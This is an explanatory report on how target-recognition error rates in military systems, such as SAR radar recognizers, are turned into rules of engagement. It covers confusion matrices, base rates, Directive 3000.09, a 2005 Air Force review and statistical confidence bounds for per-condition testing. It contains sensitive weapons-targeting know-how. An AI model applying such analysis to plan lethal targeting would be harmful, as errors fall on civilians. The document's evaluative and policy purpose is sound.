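# How target-recognition error rates become yes-or-no permissions in rules of engagement

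## What test reports say and what orders say

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and name military objects in the output of a sensor, such as a thermal camera or a radar. Armed forces use it in missile seekers, in aircraft and in the systems analysts use to search drone video. The software makes mistakes, and testers try to measure how often before a force relies on it. They produce a table showing how many tanks they showed the software and how many it missed, by day and by night, at short range and at long, with some uncertainty around every figure. A soldier or pilot instead receives an instruction that allows or forbids firing on what the software reports, and must follow it within seconds.

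It makes sense to keep the instruction short, because a gunner with an aircraft approaching at 250 metres a second cannot look up the error rate for its range and angle, and commanders want rules they can teach and later check. But an order that leaves out too much of the table may permit use where the software performs badly, or forbid it where the software performs well. Governments classify most rules of engagement and most weapon test reports, so the public record consists mainly of official procedures and a few published orders. Researchers can rarely use it to trace one weapon from its test to the order that governed it.

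### What a recognizer does

A recognizer is software that assigns an object seen by a sensor to a target class or rejects it. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes the usual design as having two stages. A prescreener searches the image for anything that stands out. A classifier then discards clutter (background objects and terrain that resemble a target) and assigns a class to each remaining object. The recognizer reports each object's location and class, with an estimated probability. Engineers call this aided target recognition when a person remains part of the decision, and the chapter puts most existing systems in that category.

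Detection means that the recognizer reports an object where there is a target. Classification puts the object in a group, such as tanks or trucks. Identification gives the specific type, such as a T-72 tank rather than a Leopard 2, though in air defence the word usually refers to whose aircraft it is. Programmes use these terms differently, which is one reason to read the definitions in a test report before the numbers.

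Even detection depends on a scoring rule. Testers commonly count a detection when the reported point lies within a chosen distance of the target's true position, so a more generous distance raises the detection probability (the share of real targets that the recognizer reports as targets) without any change to the software. Testers may also excuse misses on targets that are out of range, mostly obscured or under camouflage netting, which the chapter calls "non-spec". That is fair when a buyer wants to compare products against a specification, but less helpful to a commander whose enemy uses camouflage netting.

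### The confusion matrix and the score threshold

Testers record classification errors in a confusion matrix, which compares each object's true class with the class the recognizer reported. The invented example below has two target classes, tanks and missile launchers, and one non-target class, civilian trucks. Testers show the recognizer 100 of each in the open and 100 at the edge of a wood.

| Condition | True class | Reported as tank | Reported as launcher | Rejected |
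|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | Tank | 88 | 6 | 6 |
| Open ground | Launcher | 7 | 83 | 10 |
| Open ground | Civilian truck | 2 | 6 | 92 |
| Tree line | Tank | 61 | 12 | 27 |
| Tree line | Launcher | 15 | 52 | 33 |
| Tree line | Civilian truck | 5 | 16 | 79 |

On open ground, the recognizer reports 184 of the 200 real targets as targets of some kind, a detection probability of 92%. It also reports 8 of the 100 trucks as targets, a false target rate of 8%. At the tree line, the same software detects 70% of targets and reports 21% of trucks as targets. A truck is about three times as likely to be mistaken for a launcher as for a tank, because a launcher is essentially a truck with equipment mounted on the back.

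The entries in a confusion matrix change because a classifier works from features such as outline, length and hot spots, and the surroundings affect how many of these reach the sensor. Branches hide part of the outline. In thermal images, much of a vehicle can have the same temperature as the ground behind it, and in radar images, a vehicle in a tree line is hard to separate from the trees. *Definitions and Performance Measures* groups the state of the target, the sensor and its angle, the weather and background, and the recognizer's own settings under "operating conditions". Each combination of conditions is a test cell, which the chapter calls a bin. A confusion matrix applies only to the cell it was measured in, so it is close to useless if the conditions aren't stated.

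The matrix also doesn't show how many of the reported targets are real, which matters a good deal to the person holding the weapon. That depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among the objects the recognizer will encounter. If an open valley holds 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian trucks, the recognizer in the example will produce about 9 correct reports and 80 false ones.

Of the settings, the score threshold has the most direct effect. A typical classifier gives each object a score, and the system reports the object as a target only if the score passes a chosen value. Raising the threshold on open ground might cut the false reports from 8 trucks to 2 but also reduce the number of detected targets from 184 to 150. Lowering it has the opposite effect. To reduce both kinds of error at once, engineers need a better classifier, a better sensor or a second source of evidence.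 The matrix above therefore shows the results at only one threshold, which somebody chose. The threshold is also the first place information is lost, because an object that barely passes can appear on the screen as the same symbol as one that passes easily.

### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where and against what a force may use weapons. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves a standing set, and commanders request additions for a particular operation. In NATO, the member governments, meeting as the North Atlantic Council, approve a set for each operation, with each rule worded as a permission or a prohibition. Lower-level commanders may tighten the rules they receive but need approval from above to loosen them. Staffs then rewrite the rules for the people who will apply them, as special instructions for aircrew, fire-control orders for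 air-defence units or pocket cards for soldiers.

The rules-of-engagement card that the US-led land command issued for the 2003 invasion of Iraq is public. It required positive identification before any engagement and defined this as "reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". A soldier who could not reach that standard was to contact the next higher commander for a decision.

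Positive identification in this sense is a standard of certainty that a person must reach. It differs from identification by a recognizer, which may correctly report a T-72 that belongs to an ally or whose crew is surrendering. The card also attached no percentage to "reasonable certainty", so a soldier with a recognizer's report had no official way to convert a false target rate into a yes-or-no answer and had to judge for himself how much to trust the report.

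Air-defence units use three orders to control when crews may fire. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at any aircraft that they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft that they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. The order in force changes which recognition errors are dangerous. If a crew fails to recognize a friendly aircraft and treats it as unknown, the aircraft is a permitted target under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight".

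Orders commonly set conditions of place, time and target type. Air-defence commanders set weapons control states for particular zones and periods, and sometimes for particular kinds of aircraft. The 2003 card barred attacks on hospitals, mosques and schools except in self-defence. Its instruction to refer doubtful cases upward is a simple graded permission, since the rank of approval rises with the doubt. Public orders seldom mention error rates or the operating conditions that drive them, such as viewing angle and clutter. Limits on expected civilian deaths do use numbers, but those mostly concern a weapon's effects on people near the target. A condition of place can substitute for an error rate if the officer who drafted it knew that the recognizer was poor in towns and good in the desert. Published orders don't show whether the drafters had such figures.

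### From test cell to order

Suppose the recognizer in the table is a candidate for purchase. Test planners have already decided which cells to include, how many trials each one gets and which misses to excuse. These are meant to be technical choices, but *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes the pressures on them. One developer may have built the sensor and tuned the software to it, and another may have influence over the test site, the target set or even the performance requirements.

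Evaluators then produce summary figures. Pooled over both cells, the recognizer detects 324 of 400 targets, or 81%, and reports 29 of 200 trucks as targets, or 14.5%. If the requirement is a detection probability of at least 80% and a false target rate of at most 15%, the recognizer passes, although it would fail on both counts in the tree-line cell alone. The full table is presumably in an annex, but the result passed on to others is simply "pass". That result rests on the judgement of whoever wrote the requirement, quite possibly years earlier and without a particular war in mind. It also leaves out the confidence bounds that testers use to express the uncertainty in the summary figures.

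Passing a test does not give permission to use the weapon. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates testing and evaluation from the decision to field a system. Testing generates data under stated conditions, and evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. An authority, typically outside the test organization, then decides whether to field the system, weighing that judgement together with operational need, cost and schedule. The paper covers AI agents that plan and use tools and expressly excludes classical machine learning, so its findings about agents do not transfer to an ordinary recognizer, but the division of roles does. The paper takes no position on whether a rate is acceptable and leaves that decision to the fielding authority.

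In the United States, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), specifies who must approve autonomous weapons. *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), a commentary printed alongside the directive's text, describes the approval process. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before it is fielded. Weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator go through the ordinary acquisition process instead.

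After approval, an operational commander decides whether and where to use the weapon, and the staff writes the order. The soldier, pilot or gunner then decides whether the object on the screen meets the standard in that order. So people judge acceptability at several points, and those who make the final decision to fire probably know the least about the test data. The directive's one remedy is that, before fielding, the approving officials must verify that commanders and operators have the training and doctrine to understand the system's "capabilities, and limitations" in realistic conditions. A good course could teach a crew to distrust reports from tree lines, but the directive does not require anyone to tell the crew about the 21% or to mention tree lines in the order.

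### The testing provisions of Directive 3000.09

The directive covers autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those whose software only identifies potential targets and cues them to an operator. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. On a plain reading, its testing rules apply to target-recognition software in an armed vehicle's sight, but not to the same software in a surveillance drone or an intelligence database.

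DoD Directive 3000.09 requires "realistic system developmental and operational" testing for weapons within its scope, however the Pentagon buys them. The tests must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will function as anticipated in realistic environments, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Scharre, who led the drafting of the original 2012 version, points out that "provide sufficient confidence" replaced "ensure" in the new text. The new requirement is softer, but it better reflects what testing can show, since no finite test can ensure an error rate.

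Because a weapon's performance depends on conditions, US policy already makes its approval conditional to a degree. Under the directive, officials must monitor a fielded weapon for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. An autonomous weapon that needed senior approval needs it again if its algorithms, intended environments or intended targets become substantially different from those already reviewed. The directive also requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its set limits to stop or ask its operator.

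The directive sets no maximum error rate. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The under secretary for research and engineering oversees how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set, but the directive gives no figures and does not require thresholds to be applied cell by cell. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

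The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated June 5, 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell in early September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available to outside readers. The memorandum also defines two terms that a revision could use. Reliability is performance without failure "under given conditions", and robustness is the ability to maintain performance across varied circumstances, including ones the system was not intended for. A recognizer that works on open ground but fails at the tree line may be reliable by the memorandum's definition, but it is not robust.

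On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law and specify criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could supply error data from real use. It would have the Pentagon's operational test office check performance in realistic environments, though the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

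## The US Air Force's 2005 review of radar target recognition

Llewellyn Dougherty's *Automatic Target Recognition*, a July 2005 report by the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, is one of the few public documents that give both a recognizer's error rates and a judgement on how to use it. The board is a group of scientists and engineers who advise the Air Force's leaders. The Secretary of the Air Force and the Chief of Staff had asked how far the service could move from software that assists people to software that recognizes targets by itself. Dougherty, of the arms manufacturer Raytheon, chaired a small panel that spent nine days hearing from laboratories, contractors and military users.

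The software is long obsolete, but the report is still useful as history. Readers can see how it gets from measured error rates to a recommendation and check whether the numbers support it.

The panel concentrated on synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft sends out radar pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes into an image as sharp as a much longer antenna would produce. SAR works at night and through cloud. But a vehicle appears in a SAR image as a pattern of bright spots, which can change when the viewing angle shifts by a few degrees.

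### The test behind the figures

Appendix C of the report gives the error rates. Outside evaluators ran several developers' software on images that the developers had not seen, and got consistent results. The images had a resolution of 0.3 metres and showed 12 types of military ground vehicle that counted as targets and 15 other vehicles, called confusers, that did not. The radar's depression angle, measured down from the horizontal, was 10, 15 or 25 degrees. The evaluators also varied the background, partly hid some vehicles and included different versions of the same type, with doors and hatches open or shut and turrets turned.

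Appendix C gives results at two settings of the score threshold, one sensitive and one cautious.

| Measure | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 90% | 50% |
| False alarms from clutter | 1 per km² | 0.02 per km² |
| Targets given the correct type | 85% | 95% |
| False target rate | 50% | 10% |

The false alarm rate is the number of rocks, trees and buildings per square kilometre that the software mistook for targets. The false target rate covers other vehicles mistaken for targets, which in use could be civilian, industrial or allied. The cautious setting cut false alarms fifty-fold but missed half the targets. The software identified target types more accurately at this setting, partly because only the easier targets were left to identify.

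At the sensitive setting, the false target rate rose to 90% among target-sized non-targets. The software was flagging civilian vehicles of that size as often as real targets. Dougherty adds that most development and testing at the time failed to examine how well recognizers reject non-targets.

### The chance that a reported target is real

What a user needs is the chance that a report is real, as Kerns (2007), in *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, pointed out in a thesis on choosing between recognizers. Bayes' rule calculates it from the test's error rates and the base rate:

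chance that a report is real = (D × T) ÷ (D × T + F × N)

Here D is the detection probability and F is the false target rate. T and N are the numbers of targets and non-targets that the software encounters, which set the base rate.

If there are 100 targets and 100 non-targets, the software at its sensitive setting reports 90 of the targets and 50 of the non-targets, so 90 of its 140 reports, or 64%, are correct. At the cautious setting it reports 50 targets and 10 non-targets, so 83% are correct. If there are 1,000 non-targets instead, the sensitive setting produces 90 correct reports and 500 false ones.

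| Non-targets per target | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting | Sensitive setting, all non-targets target-sized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 83% | 50% |
| 10 | 15% | 33% | 9% |

In the last column, the recognizer does no better than a crew choosing vehicles at random. With ten target-sized civilian vehicles for every military one, 1 vehicle in 11, or 9%, is a target. Among the vehicles the recognizer reports, the share is still 9%.

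These percentages leave out clutter, which matters when the software searches a large area. Suppose 100 km² contains 10 targets and 100 non-target vehicles. The sensitive setting would produce 9 correct reports, 50 false reports from non-target vehicles and 100 from clutter, so about 6% of its reports would be correct. The cautious setting would produce 5 correct reports, 10 false reports from non-target vehicles and 2 from clutter, so about 29% would be correct.

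The same test results can therefore justify different orders in different places. A commander might want at least nine in ten reported vehicles to be real targets. In a stretch of desert that civilians have left, intelligence officers might expect five military vehicles for every nonmilitary one. Leaving clutter aside, even the sensitive setting would meet the commander's standard there. On a highway with ten civilian vehicles for every military one, neither setting would come close. An order allowing the software in the desert and forbidding it on the highway would be a reasonable reading of Appendix C, although the software is no better in one place than in the other. Whether nine in ten is the right standard depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

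Such an order depends on an accurate estimate of the traffic, which has to come from intelligence because no test report contains it. A column of refugees can make the estimate wrong within an hour. If the order specifies only the desert, a crew that sees the refugees has no written reason to stop using the software. The estimate must also account for the kind of traffic. If the few civilian vehicles left in the desert are all target-sized trucks, the sensitive setting requires nine military vehicles for each of them, not five.

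Showing the operator a confidence figure doesn't solve the problem. Bray and Erteza (2021) acknowledged in *Next-Gen SAR ATR* that the older version of the radar recognizers built at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, could not calculate its confidence correctly without knowing the ratio of targets to confusers. In *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, George, Banerjee and Moore (2018) gave the example of a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, once over Kiev and once over New York. A sensible operator might correct the figure to 90% for Kiev and 0.01% for New York.

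George and colleagues proposed software that makes this correction automatically, using records of which objects tend to appear together. But a strong expectation can suppress a true report of something unusual, such as a surprise attack. Their method guards against this by changing a reading very little when the sensor's confidence is very high. This works if the sensor rarely gives wrong readings with high confidence.

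### A separate verdict for each task

The Scientific Advisory Board advises but does not issue orders, and its report states that the conclusions are not necessarily Air Force policy. The board reached different conclusions for different uses of the software.

The panel judged that target recognition was "not yet ready for fully autonomous weapon release" because false alarm rates were too high, identification was too unreliable, and the computers were too large and used too much power for many weapons. The panel described rules of engagement and military law as strong constraints on such use, but didn't want them used as an excuse to stop research. Appendix C warns against autonomous use particularly in areas with civilian or friendly activity, where Bayes' rule gives the lowest probability that a declared target is real.

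Dougherty rated terminal guidance much better, judging it well within the technology of the day. In terminal guidance, a person has already chosen the target, and the software steers the weapon onto it in the last part of its flight. The software searches such a small area that false alarms are unlikely, so engineers can use the sensitive setting. At one false alarm per square kilometre, a search box 200 metres on each side would contain one about 4% of the time. This reasoning is sound for clutter but weaker for vehicles. If a civilian truck is parked inside the box, the small search area does not help the software reject it, so protection has to come from the person who chose the target and drew the box.

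The panel thought radar target recognition could help pilots find ground targets within small areas and identify other aircraft. It was cautious about broader uses because pilots have little time and small displays and are legally responsible for following the rules of engagement.

The review recommended software that shows surveillance image analysts where to look. According to the review, the software could not yet screen everything that a Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone, could photograph. With 1-metre radar images, false alarm rates were up to a hundred times too high. A search model elsewhere in the report assumes that a sensor covers 4,000 km² an hour. At that speed, even with the lower false alarm rates measured on 0.3-metre images, the sensitive setting would produce 4,000 clutter alarms an hour, more than one a second. The cautious setting would produce 80 an hour,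 and in the model each alarm takes one to five minutes to check.

The same error rates led to a refusal for autonomous release and an approval for terminal guidance because the two uses differ in the size of the search area and in who has already looked at the target. An order that allowed or forbade "target recognition" as a whole would not have distinguished between them.

For near-term use, the panel advised limiting the list of targets, training the software on non-targets, accepting lower detection rates and keeping a person involved. An order could include most of this advice, for instance by naming the permitted targets and fixing the threshold, but training on non-targets is up to the engineers.

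The panel also wanted an independent centre to test and certify recognizers before the Air Force bought them, as an existing centre did for inertial navigation systems. It observed that developers are naturally too enthusiastic about their own products. One programme changed its sensor between development and production, and the software then performed worse because its expensive library of target images came from the old sensor. A permission based on the earlier tests would have been out of date by the time the first production unit arrived.

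### What the published figures leave out

The public report does not give the number of images each percentage is based on, so readers cannot calculate confidence bounds from it. The 50% false target rate could come from dozens of images or thousands, and if it came from dozens, the true rate might be quite different.

The report also pools every depression angle, background and degree of concealment into one column of figures per setting. This could hide poor performance in one condition, as pooling did for the invented recognizer at the tree line. The published document is an executive summary with an annotated briefing, and a restricted version may contain more.

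The pooled false target rate also depends on which non-targets the evaluators chose. If the rate was 90% for target-sized vehicles and 50% overall, then target-sized vehicles made up at most five-ninths of the non-targets, and that many only if the software rejected all the others. The rate would be nearer 90% on a road used only by trucks and buses, and could be far below 50% among small cars. Using 50% as the rate for civilian traffic assumes that the traffic matches the evaluators' mix of vehicles, which the reader does not know.

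### Radar recognition since 2005

Neural networks have largely replaced the hand-designed features and stored templates used in 2005. On MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten military vehicles, they now identify the vehicle correctly about 99% of the time. In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded that this benchmark is nearly saturated and too limited to reflect real use. They found that performance often drops when the depression angle, the vehicle's configuration or the sensor differs from the training data, and they consider this one of the field's main unsolved problems.

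A newer public data set, *ATRNet-STAR*, makes it possible to measure the drop. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) flew a radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain, at four depression angles. They tested ten recognition methods, changing one condition at a time between training and testing.

| What changed after training | Best accuracy of the ten methods |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
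| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarization (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30° | 63.2% |
| Scene, from simple to cluttered | 33.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 60° | 21.3% |

These figures aren't comparable with those of 2005, because naming one of 40 vehicle types is harder than separating targets from non-targets, and guessing would succeed only 2.5% of the time. Their order still indicates that making a permission depend on the scene and the depression angle would exclude the worst cases, while making it depend on the radar band would add little safety.

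Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found one reason scenes matter so much. In MSTAR, each vehicle type's images had a recognizable background, which a network could learn instead of the vehicle. Shaya blacked out the vehicle in every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and a network trained and tested on what remained still identified the vehicle correctly 73% of the time. On the newer data set, Shaya's network scored 96.8% in the scenes it was trained on and 22.8% in new ones. Blacking out the background raised the score in new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. An evaluator who tested only in familiar scenes would have missed this problem.

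### Rejecting vehicles the software does not know

The panel was most troubled that software accepted so many non-targets, and preferred to fix this by training it on examples of them. Edmund Zelnio, who had advised the panel, tried a version of this with Ross and Bryant in *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection* (2005). By giving their recognizer models of non-target vehicles, they cut its false target rate on vehicles it had never seen from 50% to 35%, at a detection probability of 90%. That is progress, but with ten non-targets per target, it would raise the share of target reports that are correct only from 15% to 20%.

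No library can include every vehicle on the world's roads, but simulation makes it easier to add more. The simulator in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) produces 21,600 radar images in under ten minutes on a single graphics card. According to the paper, recognizers trained on simulated images have tended to do poorly on real ones because fast simulators oversimplify the scene, while slow, detailed ones cover too little of the variety found in real radar images.

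Modern networks have become very good at rejecting terrain. In a small experiment, Bray and Erteza trained a network on nine MSTAR vehicles and natural clutter, and it misclassified only 5 of 20,325 clutter images as targets. They then tested it on 274 images of the tenth vehicle, a D7 bulldozer they had left out of the training, and it labelled all of them as targets. This was a success for Bray and Erteza, who wanted to find vehicles of any kind among trees and fields. For a commander worried about hitting a construction site, the same result would be a 100% false target rate for bulldozers.

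Twenty years after the panel met, Zelnio was still working on the problem. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, explain that networks are overconfident about objects they have never seen, so their outputs for targets and confusers can look the same. They train groups of networks to respond strongly to targets and weakly to a few known confusers, and reject any object whose average response falls below a threshold. They then test the networks on confusers left out of training. This measures how the software treats a vehicle that nobody planned for, which a commander needs to know.

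Overconfidence also makes failures in the field hard to notice. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows why estimating a radar's current error rate from its own confidence scores tends to give too low a figure once conditions drift away from the training data. Larger models have not solved the problem. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) presents a general-purpose radar model tested on twelve benchmarks, but leaves open how well the model copes with new sensors and viewing geometry and how far its confidence can be trusted. These results come from public research, and classified recognizers may do better.

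Shaya also tested what happens when a library has gaps. He trained a network on 30 vehicle types at depression angles of 15° and 60°, and on another 10 types at 15° only. When tested on those 10 types at 60°, the network misidentified 89.5% of the images as one of the other 30 types. It identified the 30 correctly 69% of the time at that angle, so a user would have thought it fairly competent. When the training and test angles differed by 15° instead of 45°, the network put only 26% of the images in the wrong group. It had no "unknown" option, so we can't tell from this experiment how many of these errors a rejection threshold would have caught.

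Shaya derives a rule from this that doesn't require better software. The radar's depression angle is always known, so the system can compare it with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. An order could set the maximum gap in degrees. The rule would not catch a familiar vehicle in an unfamiliar scene, or a vehicle that is not in the library at all.

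## A worked test table: small samples, rare conditions and one yes-or-no rule

The 2005 review gave percentages without the number of images they were based on, and it pooled every background and angle. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Testers show a recognizer 1,000 civilian trucks, all non-targets, and count how many it reports as targets. They sort the trials into four test cells by background and range. The force has set a 3% limit on the false target rate.

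| Cell | Conditions | Trials | False reports | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open ground, short range | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| B | Open ground, long range | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| C | Clutter, short range | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| D | Clutter, long range | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All | | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |

The pooled rate is 1.8%, so the recognizer passes. It would pass even after allowing for chance, because 18 errors in 1,000 trials give an upper limit of about 2.7% on the true rate at 95% confidence. Cell D is a tail condition, meaning one with few trials and an error rate that may be far above the pooled rate.

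### When the mix changes

A pooled rate is a weighted average, and the weights are the shares of trials. Here, nine trials in ten took place on open ground. Suppose the force then deploys to a country of woods and villages, where intelligence officers expect 10% of the non-targets to appear in cell A, 10% in B, 60% in C and 20% in D. The expected rate becomes:

(0.10 × 0.5%) + (0.10 × 2%) + (0.60 × 10%) + (0.20 × 0%) = 6.25%

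That is more than twice the limit, although the recognizer's performance in each cell has not changed. The sum also assumes an error rate of zero in D, based on only ten trials without an error. The true rate there could be as high as 25.9%, which would bring the total to about 11.4%, with nearly half of the false reports coming from D, where only 1% of the trials were run.

The mix of test pictures also affects measured accuracy in civilian testing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes software that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, and a test set in that ratio gives 90.7%.

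Wiesbrock proposes listing the situations a system will meet, giving each a probability, and drawing test cases in those proportions. Testers can also reweight old results, as in the sum above, if they recorded the conditions of each trial. This is much cheaper than testing again, but it changes how much each trial counts. Under the new mix, one error among the ten trials in D would have raised the estimate by two percentage points, while one more error in A would have raised it by less than 0.02 points.

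Even with the right mix, an average can hide a high error rate for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a railway system may miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets the requirement. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must hold for each group. A force that applies its 3% limit only to the average is also choosing who bears the errors, since nearly all of them would fall on people driving trucks near trees and buildings.

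### How to compute the bounds

The 95% upper bound for D is the highest true error rate at which the recognizer would have at least a 5% chance of getting through ten trials without an error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of ten clean trials is (1 − p)^10. That chance is 60% when p is 5%, 35% when p is 10%, and 11% when p is 20%. It falls to 5% when p reaches 25.9%, so the upper bound is 25.9%.

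The method is the same when there are errors. The upper bound for A is the true error rate at which a recognizer would make three or fewer errors in 600 trials only 5% of the time. The lower bound for C is the rate at which it would make nine or more errors in 90 trials only 5% of the time. Statistical software calculates these bounds from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of errors in a fixed number of independent trials.

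"95%" means that testers who always compute an upper bound this way will set it below the true error rate at most one time in twenty.

A common shortcut takes the observed rate and adds or subtracts a margin based on that rate and the number of trials. Wiesbrock gives a version for large samples. The shortcut fails in D because an observed rate of zero produces a margin of zero, so ten trials without an error would imply that the true error rate is certainly zero.

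### Three verdicts

Testers can now compare each cell with the 3% limit. A cell passes if its upper bound is below the limit and fails if its lower bound is above it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

| Cell | Lower 95% bound | Upper 95% bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.3% | Passes |
| B | 0.9% | 3.9% | Undetermined |
| C | 5.3% | 16.8% | Fails |
| D | 0% | 25.9% | Undetermined |

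B and D are undetermined for different reasons. B has plenty of trials, but its error rate is close to the limit. If that rate stayed at 2%, testers would need about 850 trials in all to show that it is below 3%. D has hardly been tested, and 89 more trials without an error would be enough to pass it.

Each verdict has a 5% risk of error, so the chance that at least one of the four is wrong is higher. Testers who need all four to be right can keep the overall risk within 5% by allowing each verdict a risk of 1.25%. A's upper bound then rises to 1.6% and C's lower bound falls to 4.1%, so neither verdict changes.

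Judging each cell separately also removes the need to predict the mix. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so a recognizer that meets the limit in every cell meets it in any mix of them. This holds only if the trucks within each cell resemble the ones in the test.

### What a blanket yes and a blanket no lose

Suppose the force encounters 1,000 civilian trucks in the woods and villages. If its order allows the recognizer everywhere, it should expect about 62 false reports, 60 of them in C, even if the recognizer is perfect in D. If the error rate in D is at its upper bound, the total is about 114. The testers had already shown that the recognizer fails in C, but a single yes for all conditions omits that finding.

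If the order forbids the recognizer everywhere, the force loses it in A, where it works well. In a desert with the same mix as the test, 600 of every 1,000 trucks would be in A, and the ban there would prevent about three false reports. The testers showed the recognizer no real targets, so the table doesn't show how many tanks crews might miss without it. Crews also mistake trucks for tanks by eye, so a ban reduces mistakes only if their error rate is lower than the recognizer's.

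Either order can still be reasonable. A blanket yes is defensible in the desert, where the pooled rate applies, if the force cares about the total number of errors and accepts that they will be concentrated in clutter. A blanket no gives up little in the woods, because only a tenth of the trucks there are in A. A blanket no also makes sense if crews can't tell which cell they are in, for instance because they can't judge the range.

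Neither order shows whether a cell failed or was never properly tested. An officer who reads only "prohibited" doesn't learn that C needs a better recognizer while D may need only 89 more trials. A later section covers proposals for writing such distinctions into an order.

### The three verdicts in a study of laser scanners

Patel and Jung's civilian study from October 2026, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, defines the three verdicts formally. It examines whether a limit that a car's object detector meets in one condition also holds in another. The detector finds cars in the three-dimensional points recorded by a laser scanner. It combines four separately trained networks and rates a detection as uncertain when their position estimates differ or their confidence scores for a car are low. The system rejects any detection with uncertainty above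 a set threshold. The limit applies to the share of wrong detections among those accepted, averaged over frames, so it is not a limit on the false target rate.

Patel and Jung chose a threshold using recordings from one condition, applied it unchanged in another, and computed a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. They then compared the interval with a limit on that share. The limit is "applicable" in the new condition if the whole interval is at or below it, "not applicable" if the whole interval is above it, and "not determined" if the interval includes values on both sides. They moved thresholds in both directions between near and far distance, between clear weather and rain, and between two public collections of driving data, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector. They fixed the limits before computing any outcome. Three were meant as real targets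 (1%, 0.1% and 0.01%), and they used two looser ones (5% and 10%) to explore where the test could reach a decision.

Counting every frame as an independent trial decided 168 of 240 outcomes one way or the other. At the 1% limit, a threshold set on nuScenes and used on KITTI was "not applicable" in all five random splits of the data. At the 10% limit, thresholds carried over to rain or long distances often failed too.

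However, neighbouring frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same cars from nearly the same position. Patel and Jung therefore repeated the analysis, counting each continuous recording as one trial. This decided only 5 of the 240 outcomes, all of them "applicable" at the 10% limit. Showing that a 1% limit holds takes at least 299 independent trials, but the nuScenes validation set has only 150 recordings.

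At the same threshold, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. A standard quality score, which measures how well the detector's uncertainty separates right from wrong detections, would not have revealed this, because it was slightly better in rain (0.856) than in clear weather (0.844). The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not have caused the increase.

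Some thresholds met the 1% limit after a move, but they kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A system that reports almost nothing makes few false reports, so Patel and Jung recommend that anyone giving an "applicable" verdict also give the share of correct detections kept. For a military recognizer, the equivalent is to state the detection probability next to the false target rate.

The study covers one detector design, and the nuScenes networks received about half the usual training, so its error rates are weak evidence about other systems. Its advice on what to do after each verdict is more general. When a limit is "not applicable", engineers should change the threshold, add another safeguard or restrict where the system operates. When it is "not determined", they should collect more independent recordings and treat the condition as unverified in the meantime.

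### The cost of certainty

The number of trials needed follows from the method used for D. If the true rate were exactly at the limit L, the chance of n trials without an error would be (1 − L)^n. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, which gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − L)

The result is 99 error-free trials for a limit of 3%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Dividing three by the limit gives a quick approximation.

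These are minimums, and a single error raises the requirement for a 1% limit from 299 trials to 473. Even a good recognizer will probably make an error in a long test, so planners need to allow for errors. A recognizer with a true error rate of 0.5% needs about 3,130 trials against a 1% limit to keep the risks of a wrong pass and a wrong fail at 5% each, according to a planning formula that Wiesbrock gives.

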